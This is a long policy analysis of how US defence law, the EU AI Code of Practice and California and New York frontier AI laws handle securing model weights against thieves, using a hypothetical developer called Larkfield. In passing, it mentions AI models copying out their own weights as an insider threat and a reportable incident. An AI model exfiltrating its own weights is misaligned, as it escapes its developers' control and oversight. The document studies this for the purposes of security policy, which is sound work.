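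That would be a reasonable way to prevent tampering, since altering the commercial copy wouldn't affect the analysts. It would do almost nothing to prevent theft, because a thief can take the commercial copy and get the same model. If Larkfield trains a special military version, a thief who takes the commercial one misses the military training but still gets most of what makes the model valuable.

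Several things would stay outside the law altogether:

- a more capable model that Larkfield uses for its own research and hasn't sold to the Pentagon;
- the next model, while Larkfield is still training it, unless the contract pays for its development;
- any model from a competitor with no Pentagon contract;
- the owner of the rented data centre, if it has no agreement with the Pentagon and Larkfield's contract doesn't pass the duties on.

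The first two matter most because a state that wants to catch up with American developers would rather have the best internal model than last year's product, and the law doesn't protect a model until the Pentagon acquires it.

Larkfield could also refuse the work. A $200 million contract, the size of Anthropic's agreement with the Pentagon, wouldn't make up for protection that leaves the company $600 million worse off every year, even if the whole sum were profit. The Pentagon would have to pay more, ask for less protection or do without the model. RAND saw the same weakness in SecureAI, its own scheme for regulating developers through federal purchasing.

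Companies can lose military work for other reasons too. *The NDAA*, a legal commentary by Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026), describes how the Pentagon and Anthropic fell out over contract terms in February 2026. A presidential memorandum of 5 June, NSPM-11, directs agencies to end agreements with companies that show a "pattern of conduct" inconsistent with administration policy, according to Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement* (2026). If the administration dropped a developer over an unrelated dispute, that developer would no longer have a duty under section 1513 to protect its weights, even though they would be just as useful to a foreign state as before.

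### Progress since December 2025

Section 1513 requires the framework to include a timetable but sets no deadline for the framework itself or for the contract rules. The only fixed date was 16 June 2026, 180 days after enactment, when the Secretary had to send the defence committees of Congress an update on progress. The law doesn't require the Pentagon to publish the update, and there is no public sign of whether the committees received it. The Pentagon also doesn't appear to have published a draft framework or a proposed contract rule by early December.

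The history of CMMC suggests that section 1513 will take years to apply to companies. According to Crowell & Moring, CMMC began with a provision in the NDAA for fiscal 2020, and the Pentagon finalised it in the autumn of 2025, almost six years later. At the same pace, companies would have to comply with section 1513 from late 2031. The SL5 Task Force hopes to make its far stricter standard achievable by 2028 or 2029.

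On 13 July 2026 the Pentagon's chief information officer issued a memo suspending the move to CMMC's second phase. The Department of War (2026), as the administration also calls the Defense Department, cited the memo in later contracting guidance. The second phase was due to start in November and would have required outside certification for many more contracts. Without it, most contractors still assess themselves. If the AI framework is added to CMMC while the second phase is suspended, a developer might certify its own defences, which is what CMMC was meant to prevent.

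Basumallik and colleagues also doubt that the Pentagon will give security much weight against speed. They cite an AI strategy memo of 9 January 2026 in which Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, used the phrase "speed wins" and treated moving too slowly as a greater risk than imperfect alignment. They think Congress may have to press the Pentagon to weigh the two seriously, as required. The memo came three weeks after the law, so it is good evidence of the attitude of the people who must write the framework, though they could still write something different.

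Section 1512, a related provision, has firmer dates. It gave the Pentagon 180 days to adopt a security policy for the AI it uses itself, and until 31 August 2026 to report to Congress, according to AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1512* (2025). The policy must address dangers such as data poisoning, jailbreaks and unauthorised access (Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026)). The report was to identify gaps in current practice and any new powers or money the department needs, according to the Washington Examiner's *The Pentagon is cutting red tape*, published shortly before the deadline. These duties fall on the Pentagon, but the gaps it finds could help it decide what to ask of contractors.

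NSPM-11 may produce contract terms sooner than section 1513 does. President Trump's memorandum mainly pushes the military and intelligence agencies to adopt AI faster. Government Executive's *Trump memo pushes national security agencies to move faster on AI* (2026) reported that it also directs them to guard frontier models and the data centres that run them from foreign adversaries. The term "foreign adversaries" excludes domestic criminals but covers everything from a small state's hackers to a top-priority Chinese operation. The Pentagon and the intelligence agencies had 120 days, until early October, to update their purchasing procedures so they could bring in the most advanced models quickly. Crowell & Moring expects agencies to turn parts of the memorandum into contract requirements.

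### The NSA's security playbook

A second proposal in Congress was more explicit about attackers but put no duty on companies. Four members of the House of Representatives, two from each party, introduced the *Advanced AI Security Readiness Act* in June 2025. Under the bill, the National Security Agency (NSA) would write an "AI Security Playbook" to protect advanced AI from theft by "threat actors". The bill defines these as nation states and other highly resourced actors capable of such theft (U.S. House of Representatives, 2025). This definition excludes amateurs and probably most criminals, but it doesn't separate a state's routine operations from its top-priority ones.

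The NSA would decide which AI systems were dangerous enough to cover. It would look for weaknesses at developers and data centres, and identify which parts of a system would most help a thief, including the weights and core research insights. It would have to interview experts, visit AI facilities and review the companies' own safety frameworks. It would work with a federally funded research centre that had already studied how to protect models from states. The bill didn't name the centre, but the description fits RAND, which runs several.

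In the playbook, the NSA would also have identified which levels of security, if any, required "substantial involvement" by the government, and described a hypothetical project to build advanced AI in a highly secure government facility. RAND had said only that SL5 would probably need help from national security agencies. The NSA could have given a better-informed assessment because it knows from its own operations how attackers get into networks. The sponsors added a clause clarifying that this part of the playbook would not authorise any regulation.

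The sponsors mostly talked about China. They cited evidence that the Chinese company DeepSeek had used distillation to extract insights from American models (Office of Congressman Josh Gottheimer, *Gottheimer, Bipartisan Colleagues Introduce Legislation to Defend American AI Innovation*, 2025). Better protection for weights wouldn't have stopped distillation, but the bill's definition of theft also covered the exploitation of public interfaces. Americans for Responsible Innovation endorsed the bill (MacKenzie, *New Bill Would Create "AI Security Playbook"*).

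Democratic Senator Mark Kelly and Republican Senator Todd Young introduced a companion bill, which covered sabotage as well as theft (Office of Senator Mark Kelly's *Kelly, Young Introduce Legislation to Protect American AI Innovation*). According to MeriTalk, it gave the NSA more time, with a first report after six months and a final one after a year. In November 2025 the House intelligence committee included a section called "AI security playbook" in its annual bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026* (2025).

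Neither playbook bill became law on its own, but Congress seems to have enacted a reduced version as section 6601 of the NDAA that also contains section 1513. The text in AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 6601* (2025) closely matches Kelly's description of the Senate bill, including the strategies to "identify, protect, detect, respond, and recover".

| | House bill, June 2025 | Section 6601, December 2025 |
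|---|---|---|
| Attackers | Nation states and other highly resourced actors | Nation-state adversaries |
| Government's own role | NSA identifies security levels that need it, and describes a secure government project | Not included |
| Work with developers | Required | Voluntary |
| Deadlines | Reports after 90 and 270 days | None |
| Publication | A public version required | Classified or unclassified, as the NSA director sees fit |
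| Duty on companies | None | None |

The final law is clearer about the attacker because it drops the vague phrase "other highly resourced actors", but it is otherwise weaker. The NSA has no deadline, and it could share the most useful guidance only in classified form with companies it selects. It also no longer has to work out which levels of security need the government's involvement, which was probably the most valuable question in the House bill.

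Sections 1513 and 6601 could work well together. Section 1513 requires the Pentagon to base its priorities on threat reporting, and Section 6601 requires the NSA to study how states would steal or sabotage AI. The Pentagon could build its contract rules on the NSA's guidance, though neither section requires it to. Contractors would then have a list of practices designed to stop states, even if their contracts never mentioned states.

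### Bills for fiscal 2027

The House passed its version of the next defence act in July 2026 by 216 votes to 212 (Williams (2026), in *House narrowly passes $1.15 trillion defense bill*). In mid-October, the Senate's version was still the one its armed services committee had approved (Cooper and Burke (2026), in *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*).

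In May, a House subcommittee proposed AI provisions that include a programme for the Pentagon to report and fix AI incidents and vulnerabilities, and a framework to help it deploy new models rapidly. The summary in the House Armed Services Committee's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* mentions no deadline for the framework that Congress ordered in 2025. The new bill's own section 1513 is about autonomous weapons, not protecting weights.

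Representative Pat Harrigan, a Republican, offered an amendment closer to the playbook bill. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* (2026) would have the Pentagon prepare strategies to protect weights and core research insights from "highly resourced adversaries, including nation-states". The Pentagon would also assess the value of developing highly advanced AI in a secure project of its own, and consider borrowing from the Energy Department's rules for nuclear secrets. The amendment would bring back the question about the government's role that Congress had left out of section 6601, but assign it to the Pentagon instead of the NSA.

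Senator Kirsten Gillibrand, a Democrat, introduced a separate bill in June 2026 on the Pentagon's use of AI, including the frontier models it gets from contractors. The U.S. Senate's *Secure and Accountable Military AI Act of 2026* (2026) lists many "covered incidents", including theft of model weights, attempts by foreign adversaries to access a model through compromised staff, and attempts by a model to copy its own weights out. Credible evidence of a material vulnerability to theft also counts, even if nobody has exploited it. Larkfield's discovery that any one of its eighty engineers could copy the weights unnoticed might meet that test.

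## The EU Code of Practice, which makes each company name its attackers

Unlike the US defence law, the European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, covers developers whether or not they sell to a government. Article 55 requires a company that offers a general-purpose AI model "with systemic risk" to ensure "an adequate level of cybersecurity protection" for the model and its physical infrastructure. Roughly, a model has systemic risk if it is among the most capable and could cause harm on a very large scale. As adopted, the Act presumes this of any model whose training took more than 10²⁵ operations. Larkfield's model took 3.5 × 10²⁵, so Article 55 would apply if Larkfield offered it in Europe.

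Article 55 sets a general standard without specifying an attacker, and lawyers could dispute what "adequate" means. The EU fills the gap with a voluntary code of practice. Samwald, Bengio and seven other independent experts appointed by the European Commission wrote the safety and security chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, published in July 2025. CSET, the Georgetown research centre, called the chapter the clearest account so far of how the EU expects developers to test and secure their models.

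Companies that sign the Code can use it to show that they comply with the Act, although following it isn't conclusive proof. Other companies have to show compliance another way.

### How the Security Goal works

Under Measure 6.1, a signatory defines a Security Goal, which specifies the "threat actors" its security is meant to stop. When choosing these actors, it must consider its models' current and expected capabilities.

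Measure 6.2 requires the company to take measures that meet the goal, including those in an appendix that pairs each objective with a way of achieving it. For example, companies must prevent unauthorised access to stored weights by encrypting them, and track every copy in a secure register. Other entries cover background checks, limits on how fast data can leave the servers, and tests of employees' integrity. A company may use a different method if it achieves the same objective.

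To reduce the risk from insiders and hijacked accounts, one entry in the appendix requires companies to limit how many people can reach the weights without going through a specially protected interface. The appendix doesn't set a maximum, so Larkfield could try to defend giving eighty engineers this access, but it would have to give a reason.

The company would give that reason in a Model Report to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that oversees these models. Under Measure 7.3, it must use the report to state its Security Goal, describe all its security measures and explain how they meet the goal. The explanation must cover how far the measures follow international standards or other guidance, such as RAND's report on model weights. The company must also justify any departure from the methods in the appendix.

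A company normally gives the AI Office its Model Report by the time the model goes on sale, redacting only what national security law requires. For its most capable models, the company usually has to update the report at least every six months. If someone steals a model's weights, the company must tell the Office within five days of finding out.

### The attackers a company can't leave out

Measure 6.1 requires a Security Goal to name attackers "including non-state external threats, insider threats, and other expected threat actors". The Code's glossary defines "including" as introducing a minimum, so a company that left out any of the three would break its commitment.

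The glossary defines non-state external threats as operations roughly comparable to ten experienced cybersecurity professionals spending several months and up to €1 million. These attackers have major attack infrastructure but no existing access to the company. Apart from the currency, the definition is almost identical to RAND's description of a crime syndicate in OC3.

The Code defines insider threats more broadly than RAND does. Its definition covers hostile operations by people or AI systems with access to sensitive resources, and its examples include senior managers, senior researchers, disgruntled employees and industrial spies. It also covers accidental leaks and models that copy out their own weights. Larkfield therefore couldn't exclude its eighty engineers, or even its chief executive, from its list of possible threats. Anthropic only recommends controls on chief executives, but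 the Code appears to make such controls part of the minimum for every signatory.

The third category, "other expected threat actors", leaves the most to the company's judgment. The glossary doesn't define the term, and the Code never specifies whether a frontier developer should expect an attack by a foreign state, although the cost of security depends mostly on that.

### How a RAND level got into the drafts and out again

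Earlier drafts did fix a RAND level, starting with the second. The *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (Oliver, Peukert and colleagues, 2024) would have committed signatories to stopping well-resourced non-state attackers and insiders "in line with the RAND SL3 benchmark". The drafters explained that commenters on the first draft had wanted more concrete measures. They chose a level they thought appropriate and said they expected feedback on it.

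Industry critics complained that the draft was too prescriptive and would lock in safety and security practices that were changing rapidly. Slaughter and May, a law firm, noted that several large developers had said they wouldn't sign that version. The code is voluntary and would be of little use if the main developers refused to sign it, which gave them considerable bargaining power.

The *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (Oliver, Peukert and colleagues, 2025) kept SL3 but replaced RAND's benchmark, which is a list of measures, with a requirement that companies meet "at least the RAND SL3 security goal or equivalent". The drafters said they switched to an outcome-based approach in response to complaints that the requirements were too prescriptive. The measures in the draft became examples, and each company could choose how to stop the attackers.

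The third draft was stricter than the second about attacks by states. The second only encouraged companies to aim for SL4 or higher if they expected states to try to steal their weights. The third would have required a company to research and implement security in line with at least SL4 if it could reasonably foresee attacks at the OC4 level.

| | Second draft, December 2024 | Third draft, March 2025 | Final Code, July 2025 |
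|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum attackers | Well-resourced non-state actors and insiders | The same, with AI systems as possible insiders | A group comparable to ten professionals with €1 million; insiders, including AI systems; others the company expects |
| RAND level | SL3 benchmark | SL3 goal or equivalent | None; RAND's report is an example of relevant guidance |
| If the company expects states to attack | Encouraged to aim for SL4 or above | Required to research and implement SL4 or equivalent | Must include them in its goal, at no particular level |
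| Security measures | Detailed lists | Examples | A required list, with substitutes allowed |
| Research secrets | Covered | Covered | Mostly left out |

The final Code dropped the label "SL3" but kept the attackers associated with it. RAND took part in the drafting, according to *The EU Code of Practice*, a talk about the process. That may help explain why the Code kept RAND's description of a crime syndicate almost unchanged.

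Three other changes weakened the Code more. The final text doesn't specify how likely the defence must be to succeed, while RAND defines SL3 as security that "can likely thwart" OC3 operations. It also drops the requirement to reach SL4. Both drafts covered algorithmic insights, but the final security commitment covers models and their physical infrastructure, and the appendix deals mainly with weights.

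Each draft came with notes explaining its changes, but the final chapter has none, so readers have to infer why the level was dropped. Pressure from companies is the most obvious explanation. *Industry flags 'serious concerns' with latest draft of EU AI code* (Kroet, 2025) reported that the tech sector was still unhappy after the third draft. It would also have been awkward for an EU code to depend on an American think tank's scale, which the EU couldn't control. RAND had warned against treating its benchmarks as a compliance standard.

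The SL4 clause may also have caused trouble, because in practice it would have required SL4 from every leading developer. Leading states routinely carry out OC4 operations, so a frontier developer could hardly claim that such an attack was unforeseeable. But according to one of the third draft's own illustrative examples, security measures at SL4 didn't yet exist.

The change soon affected the advice companies received. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, had written a sample safety framework that called for security at RAND's SL3 or higher. The August 2025 version described the required measures as "designed to protect against threat actors" (METR, 2025). A company that copied this wording without reading the Code's glossary could easily miss that the Code still sets a minimum.

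### Who signed

By August 2025 the signatories included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, the one that requires a Security Goal.

Meta refused to sign the Code. Joel Kaplan, its head of global affairs, said the Code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act. Meta still has to comply with Article 55, and the Commission has said that companies outside the Code may get more requests for information. But Meta doesn't have to write a Security Goal or accept the Code's minimum set of attackers. If Meta defended its security as the best that was commercially practicable, as its own framework does, the AI Office would have to base its case solely on Article 55's requirement that security be "adequate".

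Refusing also matters less for a company that publishes its models' weights, because the Code's security commitment stops applying to a model once anyone can download it.

### What signatories have made public

The Code doesn't require companies to publish their Security Goals in full. They must publish summaries of their frameworks and Model Reports if this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks, but they can remove anything that would weaken security or expose sensitive commercial information. Companies could therefore describe their security measures in general terms without naming the attackers those measures should stop.

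The public has to rely mainly on the companies' safety frameworks. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Treatment* (2025) compares several of these with the Code's requirements, including Measure 6.1. Some of the frameworks, such as OpenAI's of April 2025, were written before the Code. They may differ from what the companies have told the AI Office, but they show how much some companies would have to add to meet the Code.

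| Signatory and version of its framework | Would it cover the Code's outside attackers? | Would it cover the Code's insiders? |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, July 2026 | Mostly | No, it excludes those with access to the weights |
| Google DeepMind, February 2025 | Only for models that need SL3 or SL4 | Only for models that need SL3 or SL4 |
| Microsoft, February 2025 | Mostly, for high-risk models | Mostly, for high-risk models |
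| xAI, August 2025 | Yes, taken literally | Unclear |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | Names no attackers | Names no attackers |
| Amazon, February 2025 | Names no attackers | Names no attackers |

Anthropic's ASL-3 standard leaves out insiders with access to the weights, but the Code requires signatories to guard against them. If Anthropic gave the AI Office its ASL-3 list of attackers as a Security Goal, the goal would fall below the Code's minimum. Anthropic may well have submitted a broader goal, in which case it has promised the EU more than it promises in its own policy.

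Google DeepMind's framework recommended only SL2 for models that could help with biological weapons or serious cyberattacks. The Code's minimum is higher and applies to every covered model, even if the company hasn't yet found a dangerous capability in it.

### What the AI Office can do

The Act's duties have applied to new models since 2 August 2025. The Commission has been able to enforce them only since 2 August 2026, when it gained the power to demand information, obtain access to models and order recalls, according to Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). Companies have until August 2027 to make models they released before August 2025 comply.

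The Act allows fines of up to 3 per cent of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Larkfield, with annual revenue of $1 billion, would face a maximum fine of about $30 million. This is more than RAND's suggested cap of 2 per cent but far less than the $600 million a year Larkfield would lose by buying strong protection. Only a company with revenue above $20 billion could face a fine larger than that loss.

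Losing access to the European market would hurt Larkfield more. The Commission can require a company to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. Larkfield would have a strong reason to fix its security if the Commission used this power before a theft.

The AI Office's main difficulty is checking whether a company's security works. The AI Act describes access to a model through its interface or source code, which is useful for testing whether the model can help someone build a weapon. The Act doesn't explicitly give the Office a right to inspect a data centre or have hackers test its defences. The Office can request documents, but these may not mention a copy of the weights that the company has forgotten.

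The Code requires regular outside security reviews only if a company's internal expertise is inadequate, and a large developer will presumably say that its expertise is adequate. Companies must give the Office any independent reviews they have, subject to confidentiality, but a company that is confident in its own security department may not have any. The Code also calls for frequent attack tests "as appropriate", which the company arranges itself. These requirements are weaker than those in RAND's SAFE-AI proposal, which relies on government inspections and attack tests.

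No fine or recall over the security of model weights appears to have become public by early December 2026. The Office had held these powers for only four months, and it must keep companies' information confidential, so it could dispute a Security Goal for months without outsiders hearing about it.

### Can a company still choose a weak attacker?

The Code sets a minimum that prevents the worst abuse of a company's freedom to name its own attackers. No signatory can plan only for hobbyists or ignore the threat from its own staff, and OpenAI and Amazon must add attackers to their frameworks, which named none. A company that excludes an inconvenient attacker shortly before a release, as Anthropic did with insiders in May 2025, breaks its commitment if the change takes it below the minimum.

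The security commitment, including its minimum, doesn't apply to a model whose capabilities are "inferior" to those of at least one model that anyone can download. This is sensible because a thief would have little reason to steal a model when a better one is free. But the Code doesn't say how to judge inferiority. Suppose Larkfield's model is worse than a free model at mathematics and programming but better at virology. Larkfield could cite mathematics and programming to claim the exemption, even though its model's advantage in virology is the reason to worry about theft.

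A frontier developer that warns the public about foreign spies can't easily tell the AI Office that it doesn't expect state attackers. If it does expect them, a strict reading of the Code requires its Security Goal to include them and its security measures to meet that goal. The Code supports this reading, because signatories agree to interpret their commitments in light of the aim of assessing and reducing systemic risk. But Anthropic says no frontier developer can currently stop state attackers who use novel chains of zero-days, so under this reading every leading signatory would be breaking its commitment.

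The AI Office probably won't want to reach that conclusion. It could let companies count only the state operations they think likely, or accept a plan to improve over several years. The Code gives it some room by letting companies introduce security measures in stages as their models become more capable. Either choice would be understandable, but the first could let a company leave out the attackers that matter most, and the second could let it include them in its goal without being able to stop them. The third draft would have made these gaps harder to hide by tying the expectation of a state attack to SL4.

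Following the Code doesn't prove compliance with the Act, so the AI Office can argue that a security goal that meets the Code's minimum is still inadequate under Article 55. For example, it could tell a leading developer that protection against ten criminals isn't enough for a model that foreign governments want to steal. To win that argument, the Office would have to say which attackers "adequate" security must stop, a choice the Code left to the company.

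The Code has the least power over models that a company keeps for itself. It covers security throughout development, but the Model Report isn't due until the company puts the model on the market. If Larkfield used its best model only for research, it might never have to explain to the Office how it was protecting the weights.

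## US state laws on frontier AI that require cybersecurity but name no attacker

Unlike the EU, California requires the largest AI developers to publish how they secure "unreleased model weights". This requirement, part of the state's frontier AI law, SB 53, took effect in January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act will impose the same one from 1 January 2027. Neither law names an attacker. An earlier California bill, SB 1047, and the first version of RAISE named one, but California's governor vetoed SB 1047 and New York's lawmakers rewrote RAISE.

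### How the attacker disappeared from the text

The California Legislature's *SB 1047* (2024), an April 2024 draft of the bill, defined an "advanced persistent threat", the security industry's term for a skilled intruder who gets into a network and stays there. The final text, *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), which both houses had passed by 29 August, kept the definition. It would have required developers to have "reasonable" cybersecurity protections before training a model that used more than 10²⁶ operations and cost over $100 million. The protections had to be appropriate to the model's risks, "including from advanced persistent threats or other sophisticated actors".

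The bill described an advanced persistent threat as an adversary with "sophisticated levels of expertise and significant resources" that can combine hacking, physical intrusion and deception. It didn't quantify either the expertise or the resources. A leading state's routine operation certainly fits the description, and a rich criminal gang might too. In RAND's terms, the phrase could cover everything from OC3 to OC5.

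SB 1047 also required developers to have reasonable protections, taking into account risks that included these attackers. It did not require those protections to defeat them. A court deciding whether a developer had taken reasonable care could consider how its safety protocol compared with those of companies with similarly powerful models. If every developer was equally exposed to foreign spies, each could have argued that it had taken as much care as the others.

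Even so, a forum post, *A Major Flaw in SP1047 re APTs and Sophisticated Threat Actors*, called the clause the bill's single biggest flaw and argued that the bill as a whole would make American companies less productive and help their Chinese competitors. The post quotes a version of the clause without the word "reasonable", which could be read as a duty to keep out the best intruders in the world. RAND had just said nobody could do that. The objection is much weaker when "reasonable" is included.

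After Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024, New York's legislators took up a similar but shorter bill, the RAISE Act. The version they passed in June 2025 (AGORA's *New York A6453 (RAISE Act)* (2025)) required a large developer to write and implement a safety protocol before using or releasing a frontier model. The protocol had to describe reasonable protections that would "appropriately reduce the risk" of unauthorised access leading to critical harm, "including by sophisticated actors".

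The Act didn't define "sophisticated actors", but it defined critical harm as at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion in damage, caused through weapons of mass destruction or by an AI acting criminally on its own. Even a state with sophisticated spies might therefore have fallen outside the clause if it stole a model only to catch up with American developers.

Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after vetoing SB 1047. The law firm Wilson Sonsini's *California Enacts Major AI Safety Legislation for Frontier AI Developers* (2025) calls SB 53 a "pared-back successor" to that bill. The text in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025) replaces SB 1047's reference to advanced persistent threats with unauthorised modification or transfer of the weights "by internal or external parties", which covers any attacker.

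New York Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act on 19 December 2025, but only after legislators had agreed to amend it. The version she signed still contained the phrase "sophisticated actors". MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* reports that she had threatened a veto unless they substituted California's text. The amending bill, the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, repeals the original article and copies California's phrase about internal or external parties. Hochul signed it on 27 March 2026.

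| | SB 1047, August 2024 (vetoed) | RAISE as passed, June 2025 | SB 53, September 2025 | RAISE as amended, March 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attacker | "Advanced persistent threats or other sophisticated actors" | "Sophisticated actors" | "Internal or external parties" | "Internal or external parties" |
| Security duty | Have reasonable protections before training | Write and implement a protocol describing reasonable protections | Publish security practices and follow them | Publish security practices in detail and follow them |
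| Compulsory outside audit | Yearly from 2026 | None | None | None |
| When a developer must report stolen weights | Within 72 hours, if the theft demonstrably raises the risk of critical harm | Within 72 hours, on a similar condition | Within 15 days, if the theft results in death or injury | Within 72 hours, if the theft results in death or injury |
| Maximum fine | 10% of the cost of training computation, then 30% | $10 million, then $30 million | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million |

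RAISE and SB 53 omit independent audits as well as a named attacker. SB 1047 would have required an independent auditor with access to unredacted documents to check each developer every year. An earlier New York State Senate print of RAISE included a similar audit, but legislators removed it before passing the bill. A draft of SB 53 would have introduced audits in 2030, according to an analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, but the enacted law doesn't include them.

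### Publish it, then keep to it

SB 53 applies mainly to "large frontier developers", which have trained or begun training a model with more than 10²⁶ operations and, with their affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. They must write, implement, comply with and publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks. The framework must cover ten subjects, including the company's cybersecurity practices for unreleased model weights.

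The company chooses its security practices and whether to name an attacker, so the security it owes depends on its own framework. Some companies' existing frameworks list adversaries in detail and others name none, and the security clause doesn't rule out either. A company could once break the promises in its framework and suffer only some embarrassment, but keeping them is now a legal duty. California's attorney general can seek a fine if a company doesn't follow its framework, and Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* puts the maximum at $1 million per violation.

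A company can still change the promises in its framework, but it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days of a material change. SB 53 doesn't require the justification to be a good one. Anthropic published its reasons when it removed sophisticated insiders from its list of attackers in May 2025, so the change would have been lawful under SB 53.

Companies may also redact what they publish to protect their cybersecurity, trade secrets or national security. They must describe what kind of information they removed and why, as far as they safely can, and keep the full text for five years. A company could plausibly use this to hide which attackers it can stop. The public would then be unable to tell what the company had promised, although the attorney general could presumably find out in a lawsuit.

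It's also unclear which weights count as "unreleased". The word could mean all weights that the company hasn't published, including those of a model it sells access to over the internet, or only those of a model that isn't on sale yet. The first reading makes more sense, because a thief gains just as much by copying a model that already has customers. On either reading, the clause covers research models that a company keeps to itself, which the Pentagon's procurement law and the EU's reporting duties mostly don't cover.

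The revenue test leaves a different gap, because a young company with rich investors could train a model as capable as anyone's before it has $500 million in sales. It would still have to report certain incidents and avoid false statements about catastrophic risk, but it wouldn't need a framework, so it would have no published security practices to follow. SB 1047 would have covered such a company because it counted only computation and its cost. That test is better for preventing theft, since spies would want a capable model whatever its developer's revenue.

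New York's amended law is almost the same as California's, with a few additions. A company must describe "in detail" how it "handles" security, while California requires it to describe how it "approaches" security. New York also creates an office within its Department of Financial Services, funded by large developers, and Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) describes the department's rulemaking power as broad. The department already writes cybersecurity rules for banks and insurers. It might use its new power to ask each developer which attackers its practices are meant to stop, but developers could object that the legislature deliberately removed any mention of attackers from the law.

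### Larkfield loses its weights to a state

Larkfield's existing model is too small for any of these laws to apply, so suppose it trains a new one on 30,000 chips for 100 days, using just over 10²⁶ operations. With revenue of $1 billion, Larkfield would then be a large frontier developer.

Larkfield publishes a framework committing it to protect unreleased weights "against organised criminal groups". It lists three practices: two people must approve any export of the files, a server limits how much data can leave, and all staff with access undergo background checks. The framework doesn't mention attacks by governments. The following year, a foreign intelligence service uses a zero-day to take over the server that enforces the limit, and copies the weights over several weeks. Larkfield learns of the theft months later from American officials.

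Larkfield has probably broken neither law. It described its practices and followed them, and it had never promised to stop the attacker who stole its model. It doesn't have to report the theft, because nobody has died or been hurt. If someone later uses the stolen model in an attack that kills people, Larkfield must report the attack, but it may never learn that its model was involved. A signatory of the EU Code would have to report the same theft to the AI Office within five days, even if nobody had been harmed.

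Both laws forbid materially misleading statements about catastrophic risk or how a company manages it. Larkfield could therefore be fined for announcing that its models remained safely under its control, but it would not be fined for saying nothing.

If investigators find, however, that Larkfield had suspended the two-person rule to meet a deadline, it has failed to comply with its own framework and faces a fine of up to $1 million in each state. But it would face the same fine if nobody had stolen anything, and the fine is trivial compared with the cost of strong protection.

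If the thieves had been an organised criminal group, whether Larkfield had broken its promise would depend on how the promise was worded. The theft would break "Larkfield will prevent theft by organised criminal groups", which promises a result. It would not necessarily break "Larkfield's practices are designed to protect against organised criminal groups", because a company can design its practices carefully and still be robbed. Any competent lawyer would advise Larkfield to publish the second version or to leave out criminals.

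Under SB 1047, California could have argued that protections planned only for criminals weren't reasonable, since the bill required developers to consider advanced persistent threats. Larkfield would have replied that no developer can stop a leading state and that its security was as good as its competitors'. Larkfield might have won. If it had lost, the maximum fine for a first violation would have been $14.4 million, assuming a training cost of $144 million at $2 per chip per hour. The court could also have ordered Larkfield to improve its security. Before the theft, the auditor might have questioned the plan in a yearly audit.

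New York would also have had a case before the theft under its original text, because a protocol that considered only criminals arguably failed to deal with "sophisticated actors". Larkfield would have answered that some criminals are very sophisticated.

### Why lawmakers chose disclosure

In his veto message, Newsom objected mainly that SB 1047 regulated models by their size and cost instead of by the risks of using them. He didn't single out the security clause. He agreed with the bill's author, Senator Scott Wiener, that California couldn't wait for a catastrophe before acting, but he wanted rules based on better evidence. He then set up a working group of experts. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), the group's job was to craft a policy framework for frontier models, and SB 53 builds on its recommendations.

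Legislators justify disclosure in the findings at the start of SB 53. They note that the major developers already publish safety frameworks voluntarily, but not all report consistently or in enough detail to protect the public. They argue that mandatory, standardized disclosure gives officials the evidence they lack and lets the public hold companies to account, without burdening smaller companies behind the frontier. Legislators can write stricter rules later if the evidence supports them.

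This was also close to what Anthropic had requested. In a July 2024 letter to Wiener about SB 1047, it proposed that, before any harm occurred, the state should let companies decide what goes in their safety plans and punish them mostly for failing to publish or follow a plan, or for lying about it. Anthropic endorsed SB 53 in September 2025. Disclosure also had support outside the industry. According to the California Legislature's *SB 53*, the bill's sponsors included advocacy groups that wanted strong safety rules, such as Encode and the Secure AI Project.

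Hochul objected that New York's original bill imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity". On security, the amendment did little to fix this. The original phrase "sophisticated actors" is vague, but it at least implies that preparing for amateurs isn't enough. The amended text is more specific about what a company has to publish and less specific about how good its security has to be. State Senator Andrew Gounardes, who sponsored RAISE, had compared it to requiring seatbelts and airbags in cars (New York State Senate's *Sen. Gounardes’ AI Safety Bill Passes the State Senate* (2025)). But governments set crash tests for cars rather than letting each manufacturer write and publish its own safety standard.

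Americans for Responsible Innovation makes the best-developed criticism in *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025). The group objects that a company can change its obligations by publishing an updated policy. It prefers the original RAISE Act because a duty to have reasonable protections gives the public recourse against a company that lacks them. It also wants federal agencies to be able to set standards and enforce them.

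A company can fail a duty that names no attacker, although some critics say it can't. It fails if it ignores its own framework, and an employee who notices can report it with legal protection. But losing the model weights is not in itself a failure unless the company promised a result. The laws may even discourage useful promises, because a company that names its attackers gives the attorney general more to test than one that lists "robust access controls". Customers and investors may push companies towards clear commitments, but they had that influence before the laws existed, and several frameworks still named no attacker.

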